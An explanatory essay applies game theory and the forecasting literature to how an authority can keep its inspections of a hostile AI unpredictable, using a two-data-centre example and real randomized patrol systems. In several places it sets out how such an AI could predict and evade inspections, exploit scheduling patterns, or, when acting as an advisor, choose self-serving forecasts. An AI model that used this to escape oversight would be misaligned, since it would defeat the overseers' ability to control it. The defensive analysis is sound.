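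Barak and Edelman present their claims as more likely true than false. Even if they are right, their argument gives little reason to think a near-term decision, such as an inspection next Tuesday, would be hard to predict, because they expect AI to excel over short time spans. Their argument casts more doubt on plans that depend on how a government will act years from now.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

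Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts. If a poll shows a candidate far ahead, some supporters may stay at home, which makes the poll wrong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a forecaster could in principle publish a prediction about people who would react to it and still be right.

Their proofs use a fixed-point theorem, which an election can illustrate. Let p be the share of the vote that a pollster publishes for a candidate, and f(p) the share the candidate gets after voters have read the poll. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p. Suppose the candidate would get 60 percent without a poll, but loses a fifth of a point for each point by which the published figure exceeds 50. Publishing 60 percent would lower the result to 58, making the forecast wrong. The pollster can get it right by publishing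 58.3 percent, which lowers the result by about 1.7 points, to 58.3.

If f has no jumps, at least one correct forecast always exists. The result cannot be lower than the forecast at p = 0 or higher than it at p = 100 percent, so the two must be equal at some p in that range. But if f has a jump, there may be no such p. Suppose the candidate gets 45 percent whenever the poll predicts a win and 55 percent whenever it does not. Then every published forecast is wrong. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) treats such jumps as plausible in elections, because a forecast switches from one winner to the other at 50 percent. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) describes a related problem in a model of markets, where a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

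These results concern published forecasts, and a hostile AI would have no reason to publish its forecasts. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor that is part of the world it predicts from an imaginary observer outside it. An AI is always part of the world, but if its forecast has no effect on the defender, the AI is in much the same position as the outside observer.

Keeping the forecast secret is harder once the AI uses it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a bad driver without explanation. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may then drive more carefully. Similarly, if an AI moves its work out of the first data centre the night before an inspection, an authority that notices can send its team to the second.

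An AI that advises the government is a different case, because officials do read its forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies AI systems that are rewarded for accuracy and can influence the world through their predictions. When more than one forecast would come true if announced, an adviser with its own aims could choose the one that best serves them.

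### An agent who resolves to defy prediction

Scriven's main argument applies even to secret forecasts. He considers someone who wants above all to make the predictor wrong, and calls this person a "contrapredictive". The argument has three conditions:

- The person chooses rationally among at least two actions, and is able to take any of them.
- Avoiding prediction is worth more to the person than the difference between the best and worst of those actions.
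- The person knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what it implies before having to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the person will take a certain action. The person can work this out too, and therefore takes a different action. The information led to a false conclusion, so it was false or incomplete. Scriven concludes that correct information cannot imply any particular choice. The predictor might still make a lucky guess, but could have no justified confidence in it.

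The authority with one team and two data centres meets the second condition. If the AI correctly predicts the team's location, the authority loses 6 or 10 depending on where the team is, a difference of 4. If the AI is wrong, it acts where the team is and the authority loses nothing, so avoiding prediction is worth at least 6. A minister who can either cut the power to a hostile AI or do nothing would probably not meet this condition. If cutting the power is far better than doing nothing, the minister will do it even if the AI predicts it.

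*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) points out that the argument that a person can defy prediction by copying the predictor's calculation assumes both can finish. The predictor must be able to finish its calculation for a failed prediction to matter, and the person must be able to finish copying that calculation to defy it. But the predictor has to account for the person's reasoning, which includes a copy of the predictor's reasoning, which includes the person's reasoning again. More work by either creates more work for the other, and there may be no amounts of computing power that would let both finish.

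Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that the predictor and the person could both finish their calculations. If only the predictor finishes, it makes a correct prediction that the person has no time to discover. If the predictor does not finish, it has to guess. For any person there could be a predictor with enough computing power to succeed, and for any predictor there could be a person with enough to escape. Lewis and Richardson also considered a person who puts off choosing until the calculation is complete, however long it takes. If the predictor also takes as long as it needs, the person might never finish, and Lewis and Richardson denied that a calculation could go on forever, even in principle.

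Lewis and Richardson's reply implies that prediction is not impossible in principle but depends on who has more computing power, which puts a defender with less of it than the AI at a disadvantage. Choosing at random avoids this disadvantage. Scriven noted that someone who picks among n actions with equal probability leaves the predictor a 1/n chance of being right, and Lewis and Richardson treated this as a separate method that does not depend on out-calculating anyone.

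Scriven also suggested adding more options to choose from. In his example, a country must defend two cities against an attack on one of them. If it concentrates its missile defences on one city, they have a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack there, so the country succeeds 37.5 percent of the time overall. If the attacker adds three more cities to its list of possible targets, that falls to 15 percent. An authority that trained its team to inspect five data centres would gain in the same way, provided all five were worth inspecting.

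He added that a predictor with secret insight into its opponent should not use it until the gain is very large, because the opponent will then notice and adapt. An authority that has surprised an AI in ten minor inspections therefore can't be sure of surprising the AI in an important one.

### When the defender runs a similar model

Scriven's third condition used to be hard for an institution to meet because officials rarely know how they look to an outsider. They could now give a language model the public record a hostile AI would have and ask it where the team will go next.

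An authority can measure how exposed its inspection plans are by testing a model on inspections that took place after the model's training data ended. Suppose the model predicts the right site in 40 of 50 cases. The guessing probability is then probably around 80 percent or higher, because the best possible guesser does at least as well as this model. If the model were right only half the time, a better predictor might still find a pattern it had missed, so a low score would not show that a plan is safe.

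Using the model's answer to choose the site is riskier. If the authority always does the opposite of what the model predicts, it is following a new fixed rule, and an AI that knows the rule can run the same model and reverse its answer. In the two-site case, the model would predict that the authority will send its team to the first site, which is more valuable. The authority would send the team to the second site instead, and the AI would act at the first and gain 10. If the authority had never consulted the model, the AI would have gained only 6.

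Overestimating the AI can do as much harm as underestimating it, as Scriven noted. Suppose the authority expects the AI to predict the reversal, so it sends the team to the first site. A simple AI that doesn't account for a reversal also predicts the team will be there, so it acts at the second site and gains 6. To out-think a predictor, a defender has to know how many steps ahead it reasons, and neither side's public record contains that information.

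The defender's model could also cause a leak. If an authority sends its options to an outside company's model, it reveals the plans it is considering to that company and to anyone who has broken into the company's servers. If the model is a copy of the system the authority fears, it might give a misleading answer. An older model on an isolated computer would avoid most of these problems, though it would be a worse stand-in for the AI.

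A defender's reaction can undermine a forecast of the odds as well as an exact forecast, whereas missing information and chaos undermine only the exact one. Scriven points out that someone who learns of a forecast about frequencies can falsify it. If the AI expects the team at the first site 70 percent of the time, the authority can send it there 30 percent of the time instead. Vague forecasts are harder to defy. "The authority will inspect one of the data centres" would be false only if the authority inspected neither.

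## Calculating what a correct prediction is worth

In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, the value of a correct prediction is the difference between what an opponent can gain with it and what the opponent can guarantee without it. In the two-site case, this value is sometimes several units and sometimes zero.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

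In a zero-sum game, one player loses exactly what the other gains. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, a monograph for the US Army, compares this to the pot in a poker game, which the winner takes at the other player's expense. The two-site case is a zero-sum game with these losses for the authority:

| | AI acts at the first site | AI acts at the second site |
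|---|---|---|
| Team at the first site | 0 | 6 |
| Team at the second site | 10 | 0 |

Games are easiest to solve when one action dominates another, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. In Cantwell's example, a commander's action A yields 2 or 4 depending on what the enemy does, while action B yields 2 or 0 in the same two cases, so the commander can ignore B. Neither action dominates in the two-site case, because the team should always be wherever the AI acts. If each side tries to out-think the other by choosing a fixed plan, the reasoning never settles.

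A mixed strategy breaks the circle by choosing among the actions at random with set probabilities. The authority makes a single random choice, called the draw, to decide which action it carries out that day. The mathematician Émile Borel began the systematic study of such games. In 1928 John von Neumann, working independently, proved the minimax theorem, which Bellman (1957), in *The Theory of Games*, calls the cornerstone of the subject.

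The theorem covers zero-sum games with two players and a finite number of actions. Every such game has a value, v. The defender has a mixed strategy that keeps the average loss to v or less, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that gains at least v on average, whatever the defender does. If x is the defender's set of probabilities, y is the opponent's, and L(x, y) is the defender's average loss, then:

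min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y) = v

On the left side of the equation, the defender chooses probabilities first, and the opponent sees them before replying. On the right side, the opponent chooses first. Because the two sides are equal, a player who has chosen optimal probabilities loses nothing when the other player learns them.

### Solving the two-site case

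Let x be the probability that the authority sends its team to the first site. An AI that acts there gains 10 whenever the team is elsewhere, so it gains 10(1 − x) on average. If it acts at the second site, it gains 6x. An AI that knows x will choose whichever is larger. Raising x makes the first site less attractive and the second more so, which means that the AI's best gain is smallest when the two are equal:

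10(1 − x) = 6x

x = 10/16 = 0.625

Average loss = 6 × 0.625 = 3.75

The authority should therefore guard the first site 62.5 percent of the time. Even if the AI knows this probability exactly, it gains only 3.75 on average, compared with 6 if the authority always guards the first site.

The AI can do a similar calculation. If it acts at the first site with probability 0.375, it gains 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 on average when the team is at the first site, and 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 when the team is at the second. It can do this without any information about the authority's plan, so even perfect secrecy can't reduce the authority's average loss below 3.75 if the AI uses these probabilities. To reduce it further, the authority would have to change the possible losses, for instance by limiting the damage an AI could do at either site.

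An AI that could secure 3.75 anyway gains 2.25 by predicting the fixed plan, which raises its payoff to 6. Predicting the odds of the best mixed strategy does not raise its payoff above 3.75.

This is only true if the authority has the odds right. If it tosses a fair coin every morning to choose which site to guard, its team is as unpredictable as possible, but it loses 5 on average, because the AI can act at the first site every time and succeed on half the days. If it guards the first site 70 percent of the time, it loses 4.2, because the AI does better by always acting at the second. The best odds give the AI the same expected gain at either site. When the sites differ in value, those odds make the team easier to predict than a coin toss would.

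### When the AI can also guess the draw

So far the AI has known the odds but not the draw. Suppose that it can also guess each day's draw, and is right with probability q whichever site the team is going to. It then acts at the site where it expects the team not to be. If the team is at the first site and the AI guesses correctly, it gains 6. If the team is at the second and the AI guesses correctly, it gains 10. When it guesses wrong, it runs into the team and gains nothing. The authority's average loss is:

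q × [6x + 10(1 − x)] = q(10 − 4x)

With x = 0.625, the loss is 7.5q. An AI with no information about the draw has q = 0.5, so the loss is 3.75, as before. At q = 0.8 the loss reaches 6, and above that the authority would do better to guard the first site every day, even if the AI can predict this.

An authority that expects good guesses can do better by changing its odds. Sending the team to the first site more often reduces the harm from a correct guess, since the AI then gains 6 more often and 10 less often. But it also makes it more profitable for the AI to ignore its guesses and always act at the second site, where it gains 6x. The best x makes these two approaches equally good:

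q(10 − 4x) = 6x

x = 10q/(6 + 4q)

Average loss = 6x = 30q/(3 + 2q)

| Chance of guessing the draw (q) | Best probability of guarding the first site | Loss with those odds | Loss with the 0.625 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.795 | 4.77 | 5.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.870 | 5.22 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.938 | 5.63 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.00 | 7.50 |

As the AI's guesses improve, the best mixed strategy gradually becomes the fixed plan of always guarding the first site. Compared with that plan, randomizing with the best odds saves the authority less than 0.4 at q = 0.9 and nothing at q = 1.

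The authority would have to estimate q, and an error in either direction increases its losses. If it prepares for q = 0.9 but the AI knows nothing about the draw, the AI can act at the second site every day and gain 5.63 instead of 3.75. If the authority uses the 0.625 mix against an AI with q = 0.9, it loses 6.75 instead of 5.63.

The AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to q. Against the 0.625 mix, an AI that guesses "first site" every day is right 62.5 percent of the time but gains only 3.75, because its guess does not depend on where the team is going. An AI gains 4.69 if it is right 62.5 percent of the time for each site the team might visit. An authority that tests a model on its own past inspections should therefore record the model's accuracy separately for each site.

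The calculation also gives different values for the two AIs that have the same Brier score, 0.189, when predicting an authority that guards the first site on 70 percent of days. If both act every day, the AI with slightly better odds every day gains 4.76 on average, and the AI that knows the site for certain on a tenth of days gains 4.5. If each needs to act only once and can choose its day, the AI that is sometimes certain does better. It can wait until it knows the team is at the second site and gain 10, while the other can gain at most 5.07 on average.

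An AI could infer the policy from public material, and might even calculate the 0.625 from the value of the two sites. However intelligent it is, it can't infer a properly random draw from anything published beforehand, because none of that material depends on the draw. To raise q above 0.5, it needs either a flaw in how the authority makes the draw or evidence that appears afterwards, such as a hotel booking. Randomizing therefore protects the authority against an AI that knows its doctrine, incentives and habits, but gives little protection if the AI can see where the team is going.

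### The Battle of the Bismarck Sea

In some games even a perfect prediction is useless. The best-known military example comes from *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954), which applied von Neumann's theory to two decisions from the Second World War, including one made before the Battle of the Bismarck Sea.

In early 1943 the Japanese were about to send a troop convoy from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. It could go north or south of the island. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, had to decide where to concentrate his planes. Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, sets out the game as follows:

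1. Either route takes three days.
2. A storm would hide the convoy for the first day on the northern route. The southern route would stay clear.
3. If Kenney's planes are on the wrong route, he loses a day moving them.

This gives the number of days on which Kenney could bomb the convoy:

| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Planes in the north | 2 | 2 |
| Planes in the south | 1 | 3 |

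The Japanese never do worse by going north. If the planes are in the north, they face two days of bombing on either route. If the planes are in the south, they face two fewer days of bombing by going north than by going south. Kenney can work this out, so he should put his planes in the north.

This pair of choices is a saddle point, meaning that each side has a fixed plan and neither gains by changing it, even if it knows the other's plan. If a spy told Kenney that the convoy would go north, he would put his planes in the north, as he would have done anyway. If a spy told the Japanese where Kenney's planes were, they could change route, but they would still face two days of bombing. Neither commander would therefore have any reason to choose at random or to pay for the spy's information.

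Both sides did choose the north, and the main air attacks came on March 2 and 3. The Allies sank all eight transports and four of the eight destroyers.

A correct prediction is worthless here only if both sides choose sensibly. If the Japanese had decided to go south and Kenney had found out, he could have had three days of bombing instead of two. If a game has a saddle point, a defender can safely publish its plan as long as that plan is the saddle-point choice.

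To check for a saddle point, a defender first finds the worst loss it could suffer from each of its own actions and takes the smallest. It then finds the least the opponent could gain from each of the opponent's actions and takes the largest. If the two numbers match, there is a saddle point and the defender can use a fixed plan. In the two-site case there is none, because the authority's smallest worst loss is 6 and the AI's largest guaranteed gain from a fixed action is 0. Where the loss falls between 0 and 6 depends on which side can predict the other. If both sides randomize optimally, the expected loss is 3.75.

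If the AI could act at both sites at once, it would gain 6 from the second site when the team guarded the first, and 10 from the first site when the team guarded the second. The authority should then guard the first site every day and lose 6. This is a saddle point, so prediction is again worth nothing to the AI, because it would act at both sites wherever it expected the team to be.

### Capabilities and intentions

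Haywood used the battle to examine a rule in American military doctrine that told a commander to choose the action with the best prospects given everything the enemy was capable of doing. The alternative was to estimate what the enemy intended and plan for that. Haywood considered the rule conservative and thought game theory could help a commander calculate the risk of departing from it.

If Kenney plans against capabilities, he compares the worst outcome of each choice. That is two days of bombing with his planes in the north and one day with them in the south, so he picks the north. Suppose he instead estimates a probability p that the convoy will go south. Putting the planes in the south then yields 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p days on average, which beats the two days he is sure of in the north only if p is above 0.5. If he was 60 percent sure, acting on his estimate would gain him a fifth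 of a day on average, with a 40 percent chance of getting only one day.

A plan based on an enemy's capabilities already assumes the worst reply, so an enemy who predicts the plan can't do more damage than the planner expected. That makes such a plan attractive against an AI. The defender also doesn't have to predict the AI, which may be much harder than it is for the AI to predict the defender. In 1962, American estimators recognized that the Soviet Union could put missiles in Cuba but misjudged whether it intended to.

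Conservative planning can still be wasteful when there is no saddle point. An authority that prepares for the worst but considers only fixed plans guards the first site every day and loses 6 to any AI that has read the doctrine. If it also considers mixed strategies and compares their average results, it chooses the 0.625 mix and loses only 3.75 on average.

Haywood thought mixed strategies presented more difficulties but might be useful, particularly for small military organizations. One plausible reason is that small units make similar decisions repeatedly and so benefit from a good average, while a general fighting one decisive battle randomizes only once. An authority using the 0.625 mix loses 3.75 on average, but on any particular day it loses 0, 6 or 10. If the AI acts at the first site, the chance of losing 10 is 37.5 percent. That loss would be harder to justify to a parliament than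 a decision to keep the team at the more valuable site.

### Announcing the odds

In a Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it before responding. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, the follower learns the probabilities but not which action was chosen. Software based on such games has helped schedule police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and air marshals on American flights.

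Commitment can be better than secrecy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give an example in which the leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader always gets 1 more from a than from b. If both players choose in secret, the follower can infer that the leader will choose a and responds with c, so the leader gets 1. Suppose the leader instead commits publicly to choosing a with a probability just under one half. The follower now does slightly better with d than with c, and the leader gets almost 2.5. Secrecy hurts the leader in this game because the follower can easily infer a secret choice and responds with c.

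In a zero-sum game, commitment makes no difference to the best strategy or its average result. The authority could publish "62.5 percent" on its website without losing anything, as long as it kept each draw secret.

Korzhyk and colleagues asked when the same is true of security games that are not zero-sum. In their model, a defender has a limited number of teams, an attacker picks one target, and guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They prove that the best strategy to announce is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't see the odds, provided that a team able to guard a group of targets could also guard any smaller part of the group. Defenders who meet this condition, such as an inspection team that visits one site at a time, don't need to find out whether anyone is watching.

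Air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues construct a case of this kind, in which one team can guard either of two fixed pairs of targets. The defender does well if the attacker chooses one target in the first pair and badly if the attacker chooses the other. The best announced plan guards the first pair only half the time, which makes the attacker willing to choose the target that is better for the defender, and the defender gets a payoff of 9.5. If the attacker can't observe how often each pair is guarded, the defender's only equilibrium plan is to guard the first pair all the time. The attacker then chooses the target in that pair that is worse for the defender, who gets −2.

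The two kinds of strategy can also differ when an attacker can hit several targets at once. In random games with a single attack, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the best announced strategy was almost always an equilibrium strategy in the secret game too. In a relatively large number of the games with multiple attacks, it was not. This matters because an AI that can run many copies of itself might well act in several places at once.

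When the strategies differ, the defender has to decide whether the attacker knows the odds. An AI that can work out a policy from public evidence is in the same position as a follower who has seen it, so the Stackelberg model fits better as the AI gets better at inference.

A commitment also has to be believable. Air marshals could have more flexible schedules if they flew part of a tour as ordinary passengers, but they would have to commit to doing nothing if someone hijacked the plane. Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that attackers would believe this. Attackers might also doubt an authority that promised to leave the first data centre unguarded 37.5 percent of the time, especially if it tended to guard the centre anyway whenever it felt nervous. An AI that noticed this habit would respond to the actual odds instead of the published ones.

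### How far to trust the numbers

The 3.75 figure depends on the assumptions that the AI's gains equal the authority's losses, that both are known, and that the table includes everything the AI could do. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

Real conflicts are rarely zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues say that none of the deployed security games are, because an attacker also cares about factors such as the cost of an attack and its propaganda value. Both sides can be better off if the attacker gives up a sensitive, heavily guarded target for an unguarded one that the defender hardly values. Similarly, a hostile AI might want something from a data centre that has little to do with what the authority fears losing there.

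The 0.625 mix is fairly robust to this. It makes the authority's average loss 3.75 at both sites, wherever the AI acts and whatever its aims are. The authority could do better if it knew those aims. Suppose the authority still loses 10 at the first site and 6 at the second, but the AI gains 6 at the first and 10 at the second. By guarding the first site slightly more than 37.5 percent of the time, the authority could steer the AI towards the second site and lose only about 2.25. But if the authority was wrong about the AI's aims and the AI acted at the first site, it would lose about 6.25. This is again Haywood's choice between planning for an opponent's capabilities and planning for its intentions, and an AI's intentions may be very hard to read.

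The payoffs are also guesses. Cantwell notes that, half a century after Haywood's article, the US Army still had no official method for valuing each outcome. His monograph proposes a ten-step procedure and applies it to the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, but the procedure still depends on how well the commander understands the situation.

How much an error in valuing a site matters depends on its direction. If two sites are worth a and b, with a the larger, the best mixed strategy is to guard the more valuable one with probability a/(a + b), for an average loss of ab/(a + b). If the first site is worth 10 and the authority thinks the second is worth 6, it guards the first with probability 0.625. If the second site is really worth 9, the authority loses 5.63 on average, compared with 4.74 for the correct mix and 9 for always guarding the first site, so randomizing still helps considerably.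 But if the second site is really worth only 2, randomizing with the wrong estimate is worse than the predictable plan, because the same mix loses 3.75 while always guarding the first site loses 2.

Randomizing also helps less when the stakes are very unequal. Compared with always guarding the more valuable site, the best mix reduces the expected loss by b²/(a + b). With sites worth 10 and 6, that is 2.25. If an AI at the first site could seize control of the country's power supply, and the authority valued that loss at 100, the reduction would fall to 0.34, and the team would be at the first site 94 percent of the time. In many plans against an AI takeover, one outcome may likewise be so much worse than the others that the defender can vary its actions very little.

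The list of possible actions can be wrong too. Suppose the AI has found a third data centre, worth 8, that the authority doesn't know the AI can use. The AI acts there and gains 8 without predicting anything. If the authority had known about the third site, it could have randomised its one team across all three and reduced the average loss to 5.11. The minimax theorem's guarantee covers only the actions in the table, and an AI that is better than humans at finding options would be particularly likely to have others.

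The Bismarck Sea game had a gap of this kind. Bainbridge assumes, as both sides did from experience, that damage rises in proportion to the time under attack. But Allied crews had been practising a new way of attacking ships from just above the water, which surprised the Japanese, according to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force. Japanese staff had run war games before the voyage and expected to lose four transports out of ten. They chose the better route according to the table and lost every transport.

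Who knew what can stay unsettled for decades. The Allies had read coded Japanese messages about the convoy's destination and approximate arrival date, so Kenney's success does not show that inference can work without a leak. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (Ravid, 1990) reports that facts revealed long after Haywood's article bear on the core of its analysis. A defender drawing up a table today has a harder task, because they must decide before the event whether the AI will know the policy, the draw, both or neither.

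## Randomizing in practice and the ways it fails

In theory, an authority can publish the odds of its mixed strategy as long as it keeps each draw secret, but officials can go wrong in working out the odds, making the draw or obeying the result. Police, air marshals and the US Coast Guard have used such draws to schedule patrols since 2007.

### The procedure

1. List the actions that staff can really carry out. If the draw lands on something impossible, someone has to improvise, and will probably fall back on a habit.
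2. Estimate the loss for each pairing of a defender's action with an opponent's action. These are guesses, so repeat the calculation with different values to see how much the odds change.
3. Compute the mix. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues (2012), in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, explain why simpler rules fall short. Equal odds ignore differences in value between targets, and odds based only on value ignore how an intelligent attacker will respond.
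4. Make the draw with a physical random source, as late as possible. An opponent can't learn the result before the draw takes place, and a late draw leaves little time for preparations to reveal it.
5. Carry out the result without overruling it. The calculation assumes that staff use the computed odds, and a veto changes them.
6. Check the record for patterns, because an opponent will.

A physical source, such as dice, is safer than most software, which calculates "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can repeat every draw. But people can also use a physical source badly. In December 1969 the US government drew capsules containing birth dates to set the order for drafting young men. Officials had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them poorly. January birthdays got an average draft number of about 201 and December birthdays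 about 122, when the expected average for each was 183.5.

In Colorado's election audits, counties first submit records of the ballots they have counted. Officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit seed, and a published program uses it to pick the ballots that auditors will check by hand. Because the dice are rolled after the records are submitted, nobody tampering with the count could have known which ballots would be checked. Anyone can rerun the program afterwards to confirm the selection.

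Checking the record can expose a habit that staff haven't noticed. Before 2007, police at Los Angeles airport rotated their road checkpoints with some random changes. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, found that the police never used the same checkpoint two days running. Choosing among five roads with equal probability each day would produce about 20 such repeats in 100 days. An attacker who noticed this pattern would know one road that would have no checkpoint the next day.

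Short records are less informative. In one week under the new system, the police left one checkpoint unused in all 21 time slots, and the next week they used it in three. That much variation is normal for a random schedule, so a defender needs months of records to tell a pattern from chance.

Failing to break a pattern can lead to heavy losses. In December 1972, American B-52 bombers attacked Hanoi on three successive nights using similar routes, heights and timing. The Americans lost six bombers on the third night, and commanders then varied their tactics. Weaker jamming equipment on some bombers also contributed to the losses.

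### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

The Los Angeles airport police began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to place road checkpoints, and soon afterwards to assign dog teams to terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how the program produces a schedule.

Security experts first give each target four values: what the police and the attacker each gain or lose if an attack meets a patrol, and if it does not. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the attacker loses 10 if a patrol is there and gains 30 otherwise. If the patrol is there with probability c, the attacker expects:

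30(1 − c) − 10c = 30 − 40c

An attack on that target therefore stops being worthwhile once the police guard it more than 75 percent of the time. The police can't guard every target that often, so the program has to divide limited coverage among them.

The experts also describe several types of attacker and estimate how likely each is, for instance a 20 percent chance of a well-funded group and an 80 percent chance of an amateur. The program treats the problem as a Stackelberg game in which every type of attacker knows the probability of each checkpoint placement, and finds the probabilities that give the police the best average result. It then uses them to pick a placement at random. With two checkpoints to place on roads A, B and C, it might choose A and B with probability 70 percent, and the other two pairs with 15 percent each.

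In one test, the estimated mix of attacker types made little difference. Pita and colleagues varied the share of one of two types from 10 to 90 percent, and the best odds stayed the same. This is reassuring about errors in the estimated mix, but not about errors in the values of the targets.

In simulations using the airport's own values, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better (average score 1.11) than six teams assigned with equal odds (−1.47). Part of this advantage arose because the simulation used the same values and the same kind of attacker that the program had planned for.

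The field data are harder to interpret. Officers found 4 drug offences at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. Jain and colleagues caution that the number of checkpoints also changed. Ordinary travellers carrying drugs also differ from terrorists who have studied the schedule. The checkpoints seem to have found more offences under ARMOR, but we can't tell from these data whether random placement was the reason.

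### Air marshals

The Federal Air Marshal Service has the same problem on a much larger scale, with thousands of marshals and tens of thousands of flights a day. Each marshal's flights can't overlap and have to end back home. A scheduling program called IRIS handles these constraints. The service started using it in October 2009, in a limited trial on international flights.

Valuing every flight separately would have been impractical. In a test with 2,571 flights, officials would have had to enter four numbers for each flight, or 10,284 in total. They instead entered 114 values for characteristics of flights, and the program, IRIS, combined these into a value for each flight. It then computed how often to cover each flight and drew a schedule at random. In a simulation with made-up values, giving every flight equal odds of being covered achieved only 81 percent of IRIS's result.

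According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the service still used IRIS in 2020, and its parent agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), had independently found IRIS useful. The service did not release the details of its own evaluation.

Random assignment within each group of flights can't correct a poor division of air marshals between the groups. *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the service's officials first divided the year's resources between domestic and international flights without considering risk. They then chose priority areas within the United States by asking 30 experts for their intuitive views. GAO later recorded that the service had acted on its recommendation to assess the risks there.

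### Coast Guard patrols

The program PROTECT (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) has scheduled Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. It divides the port into nine areas. Each patrol starts and ends at the base, and the crew can pass through an area quickly or stay to check it more thoroughly. Risk analysts valued the targets by the deaths and economic damage that an attack could cause. The program computes a probability for each combination of areas and activities, then draws a patrol using these probabilities and picks a random starting time.

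Unlike ARMOR and IRIS, PROTECT assumes that the attacker makes mistakes:

Probability of attacking target i = e^(λUᵢ) / Σ e^(λUⱼ)

Here Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain from target i, the sum runs over all the targets, and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best one. At λ = 0, the attacker chooses at random. An and colleagues used λ = 1.5, which means that an attacker choosing between two targets whose expected gains differ by one unit picks the better one 82 percent of the time.

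A very capable AI would presumably make fewer mistakes, which favours the ordinary minimax mix. But the defender makes mistakes too, since other duties can pull a crew off its patrol. When An and colleagues added such errors to their simulation, PROTECT's mix did better than the minimax mix at every λ they tested, up to 6. The minimax mix leaves several targets equally exposed, so a missed patrol easily makes one of them the weakest. A defender with unreliable staff should therefore allow for missed patrols when computing its mix, even against an AI that calculates perfectly.

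The Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after the change. Under the old schedule, patrols peaked on the fifth day of the week and were few on the second. Afterwards the second-day dip disappeared, and crews visited the more valuable areas consistently. This comparison directly measures changes in predictability, which is more relevant here than arrests. A team playing terrorists also judged that the new patrols deterred attacks better. Crews reported more illicit activity with no extra boats, but they had also received new guidance on how to patrol.

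### Measuring deterrence

None of these evaluations counts the attacks that patrols prevented. If nobody attacks an airport for a year, the patrols may have deterred someone, or there may have been no one to deter. The number of smugglers caught is also ambiguous, since an effective patrol might catch more at first and fewer later, once smugglers stay away.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the TSA had no information on whether air marshals deterred attacks, although deterrence was one of their main purposes and the programme cost about $800 million a year. The TSA responded by commissioning several studies. A proper experiment would alternate old and new schedules for months while everything else stayed constant. Jain and colleagues decided against one, partly because attackers watching a changing schedule would react differently than they would to a settled one.

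Researchers have been able to run controlled experiments on the Los Angeles Metro, where related software scheduled patrols. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls this the largest field evaluation of such systems by duration and number of officers. Fare evasion is much easier to study than terrorism because it happens every day.

### Why people should not make the draw

People asked to behave randomly usually switch between options too often. In a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Paul Bakan, 70 students each made up a sequence of 300 coin tosses, and they typically switched between heads and tails more often than a real coin would. Across many studies, people switch about 60 percent of the time instead of 50, so an opponent could be right 60 percent of the time by always betting on a switch. The Los Angeles police made the same mistake when they avoided repeating a checkpoint.

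People randomize better when playing against an opponent, but not well enough to be unpredictable. In 1987 Barry O'Neill had 25 pairs of students play a simple card game 105 times. In theory, one player in each pair should win 40 percent of the rounds, and those players won 41 percent. The students used roughly the right odds overall, but when James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-examined the data in 1990, they found that many players' choices depended on earlier rounds, which a predictor could exploit.

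In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Labs built machines to predict people's choices in matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to make the same choice as the other, who tries to choose differently. David Hagelbarger built *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, which used electrical relays to look for patterns in its opponent's play. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3 percent. The margin is small, but chance would almost never produce it over so many rounds.

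Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine. It tracked whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether the player had switched between them, which gives eight possible situations. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes Shannon's memo on the design. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won about 55 rounds for every 45 that Hagelbarger's won. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rebuilt both in software and confirmed that Shannon's wins (*On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines*).

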